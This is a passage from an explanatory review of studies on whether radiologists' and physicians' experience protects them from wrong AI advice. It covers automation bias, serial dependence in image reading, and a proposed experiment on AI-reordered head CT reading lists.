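The largest study found no link between radiologists' experience and how much AI assistance helped them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities for 15 findings. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding, from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far it was from a reference value.

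With AI, the change in individual readers' error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. Years of experience did not predict who would improve, nor did specializing in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. When the researchers combined the three factors, the readers they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

This result is compatible with Dratsch's because Dratsch's team looked at how readers responded to wrong suggestions, while Yu's measured the average effect of an AI system that was usually close to the truth. The system was within 20 points of the reference in about 176,000 assessments and more than 80 points off in 371. In those 371, AI assistance increased the radiologists' error by an average of 17 points. Even if experts resisted such bad predictions much better than novices, the overall average would hardly change.

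Yu's team also identified a statistical mistake that could make weak readers seem to gain the most from AI. A radiologist who does badly on a set of scans partly through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same scans to measure both skill and improvement, they can mistake this recovery for a benefit of the software. When Yu and colleagues did this deliberately, weaker readers appeared to gain significantly more (p < 0.001), but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate scans.

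Grouping readers by seniority avoids this problem, but the results are still uncertain. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a Singapore study, AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points among junior residents, 8.7 among senior residents and 2.0 among consultants. The consultants' gain was not significant, but its confidence interval (−1.9 to 6.4) includes the junior residents' gain. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience.

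The wider literature is just as divided. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts gained more. It describes the effect of expertise on how clinicians respond to AI advice as mixed. An earlier version of the review counted 11 studies on that point, of which four found that experts followed the AI less often than novices and seven found no clear relationship.

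### Physicians with AI training

Knowing how AI fails might protect a doctor as well as clinical experience does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases.

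Physicians who had access to the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

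The training didn't make these physicians immune. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Clinical experience seems to have helped more in a study led by Orson Xu, published in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026. Almost 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged images of skin conditions with AI advice. The researchers varied the kind of explanation given with the AI's diagnosis, and whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgment. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

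In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. That would explain why timing matters, because a physician who sees the AI's answer first may not yet have a diagnosis to check it against.

### Easy cases and hard ones

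Advice may affect readers most when a finding is visible but easy to miss, rather than on the hardest cases. In Gaube's study, advice made a large difference on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Participants did fairly well on one other X-ray whether the advice was right or wrong, and did poorly on another even with right advice. Readers don't need advice on an obvious case, and even good advice may not convince them on a very difficult one.

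Expertise would then reduce, but not eliminate, the cases in which advice can mislead a reader. The false alarms in Kim's study were loops, small branches and funnel-shaped widenings of normal arteries. Experienced neuroradiologists have probably seen many of these, which would explain why the marks didn't sway them. A kind of error they had never seen might mislead them more easily.

The residents' results also weakly suggest that case difficulty matters. With wrong estimates, the advanced residents' accuracy in choosing the next step fell from 88% to 80% on borderline cases but did not fall on clearly benign or malignant ones. The drop was only two answers out of 25, so it could easily be due to chance.

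Experts can also correct software that misses something. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) examined seven radiologists' readings of X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. At least five of the seven disagreed with the AI 86 times, and they were right 76 times. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. But the count leaves out cases where most radiologists accepted a wrong AI result, so it can't show how often the software misled them.

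Images of the small, faint bleeds that triage tools tend to miss give even an expert relatively little evidence, so the absence of a flag could influence the expert's judgment more. None of these experiments measured whether the difference between experts and novices shrinks as findings get harder to see.

### Whether experts notice

Radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often as advice from a supposed colleague. In four of the five studies of attitudes in the 2026 review, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or considered it less helpful. A hospital can't assume that radiologists who say they distrust a tool are safe from its errors.

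Experts seem to notice some wrong advice. In Gaube's study, radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, while other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Both groups were also less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. But half of the radiologists' diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, so some radiologists probably had doubts and followed the advice anyway.

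In the breast imaging study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating for wrong estimates was 1 among advanced residents and 3 among early-stage residents. The more experienced group noticed the errors and avoided them, though the errors were large, with wrong estimates at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones.

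Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up on a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. More experience wouldn't remove that pressure, since it comes from the legal risk of dismissing a finding that turns out to be right.

### The pull of the previous image

One experiment with radiologists did vary the order of images. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues, 2021), 13 radiologists and radiology trainees looked at blurred shapes that stood for lesions, each shown on part of a mammogram for half a second. After seeing each shape, they adjusted a second one to match it. The shapes came in random order, so the researchers could measure whether each one affected the next judgment.

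The radiologists' answers shifted about 13% of the way toward the previous shape, compared with 14% for 11 untrained students. The shift was largest when the two shapes were similar and, among radiologists, when the shapes appeared close together on the screen.

The result shows that radiologists are subject to this basic effect, but it is weak evidence that expertise gives no protection when they read real scans. The radiologists were no better than the students at the task, with an average error of 9.2 units against the students' 8.9. Matching a blurred shape evidently didn't draw on what they know about breast cancer, so that knowledge could have done little to help.

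Active reordering puts suspicious scans next to each other, so a flagged scan without a bleed would more often follow one with a bleed. If the first scan influenced the second, the radiologist might see a bleed that isn't there. But the effect had faded by the third image, after about 10 to 15 seconds, and a head CT takes several minutes to read. This influence is more plausible for chest X-rays, which a radiologist may read in seconds.

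### From suggestions to a reordered list

Apart from Manassi's, these experiments varied suggested diagnoses, marks on images or risk estimates, and none varied a case's position in a queue. The results therefore apply more directly to visible flags than to list position.

Even a visible flag leaves more room for independent judgment than the ready-made diagnoses given in most of these studies, because the radiologist still has to find the bleed and decide what it is. The absence of a flag is an even weaker signal. Wrong flags should therefore mislead experts less often than wrong suggestions misled the most experienced readers in Dratsch's study.

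Machine flags could be more misleading in everyday use than in experiments, partly because errors are much rarer. Dratsch's system was wrong on 30% of the mammograms after the practice set, whereas Emory's embolism tool was wrong on about 2% of exams. A radiologist who rarely catches a mistake gets few reminders to check the tool. Many of Kim's readers assumed that the software had been designed to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed.

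The other is timing, because a triage flag has to appear before the radiologist opens the exam, which is when Xu's physicians were most likely to defer. A hospital could hide the flag and still move the case, as Geisinger did, but radiologists who knew about the sorting could guess what the software had found from the case's place on the list.

Radiologists don't seem to follow the order of a list more closely as they gain experience either, since those at the teleradiology company departed from it more often with each year they worked there. Where residents write the first report, the first person to respond to the flag may have the least experience with which to question it.

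### An experiment on list position

A direct test would need head CTs with known findings and readers at several levels of experience. The most informative scans would be those with bleeds that the software missed, because active reordering moves those scans down the list. Each reader would work through four lists, all with some of these scans near the end.

| List | Actual order | What readers are told about the order | Flags |
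|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | It is random | Hidden |
| B | Random | AI put the most suspicious scans first | Hidden |
| C | Sorted by AI | It is random | Hidden |
| D | Sorted by AI | AI put the most suspicious scans first | Visible |

List A would also include missed bleeds near the start. Comparing these with the ones near the end would show the effect of position alone, including fatigue. Comparing each of the other lists with A would show the effect of readers merely believing that the end of the list is low-risk (B), of making disease rarer near the end (C), and of combining active reordering with visible flags (D).

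A computer would rotate the scans so that each one appeared on every list for some readers, but no reader saw it twice. A separate group would first read the scans without AI, and the share who found each bleed would measure its difficulty. The researchers could then check whether any advantage for experts disappears on the hardest bleeds. After each list, readers would estimate how much the order and the flags had affected them, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the actual miss rates.

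The experiment would need many more readers than most earlier ones; Dratsch's most experienced group, for example, had five. Suppose novices missed 16% of these bleeds on list A and 30% on list D, while experts went from 16% to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two groups' increases, the experiment would need about 1,050 readings of these bleeds from each group on each list. If each reader saw ten such scans per list, that would require about 105 novices and 105 experts, even if each person's readings are treated as independent.

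Realistic lists would also be too long for a laboratory study. If the software missed five bleeds in every 1,000 exams, a list with ten missed bleeds would contain 2,000 scans and take about 200 hours to read at six minutes each. The researchers would have to make missed bleeds much more common than in practice, which would weaken the effect of rarity they wanted to study.

A hospital network could avoid this by adding old scans to real reading lists a few at a time, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and randomly placing each one near the top or bottom. Twenty scans would take each radiologist about two hours in total, and staff would have to intercept the reports before anyone acted on them. A backlog of routine outpatient scans would work better than an emergency list, because it is long enough for position to matter and a few extra minutes would rarely harm anyone on it. On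 an emergency list, the extra scans would delay urgent patients when the list was long, and the top and bottom would hardly differ when it was short.
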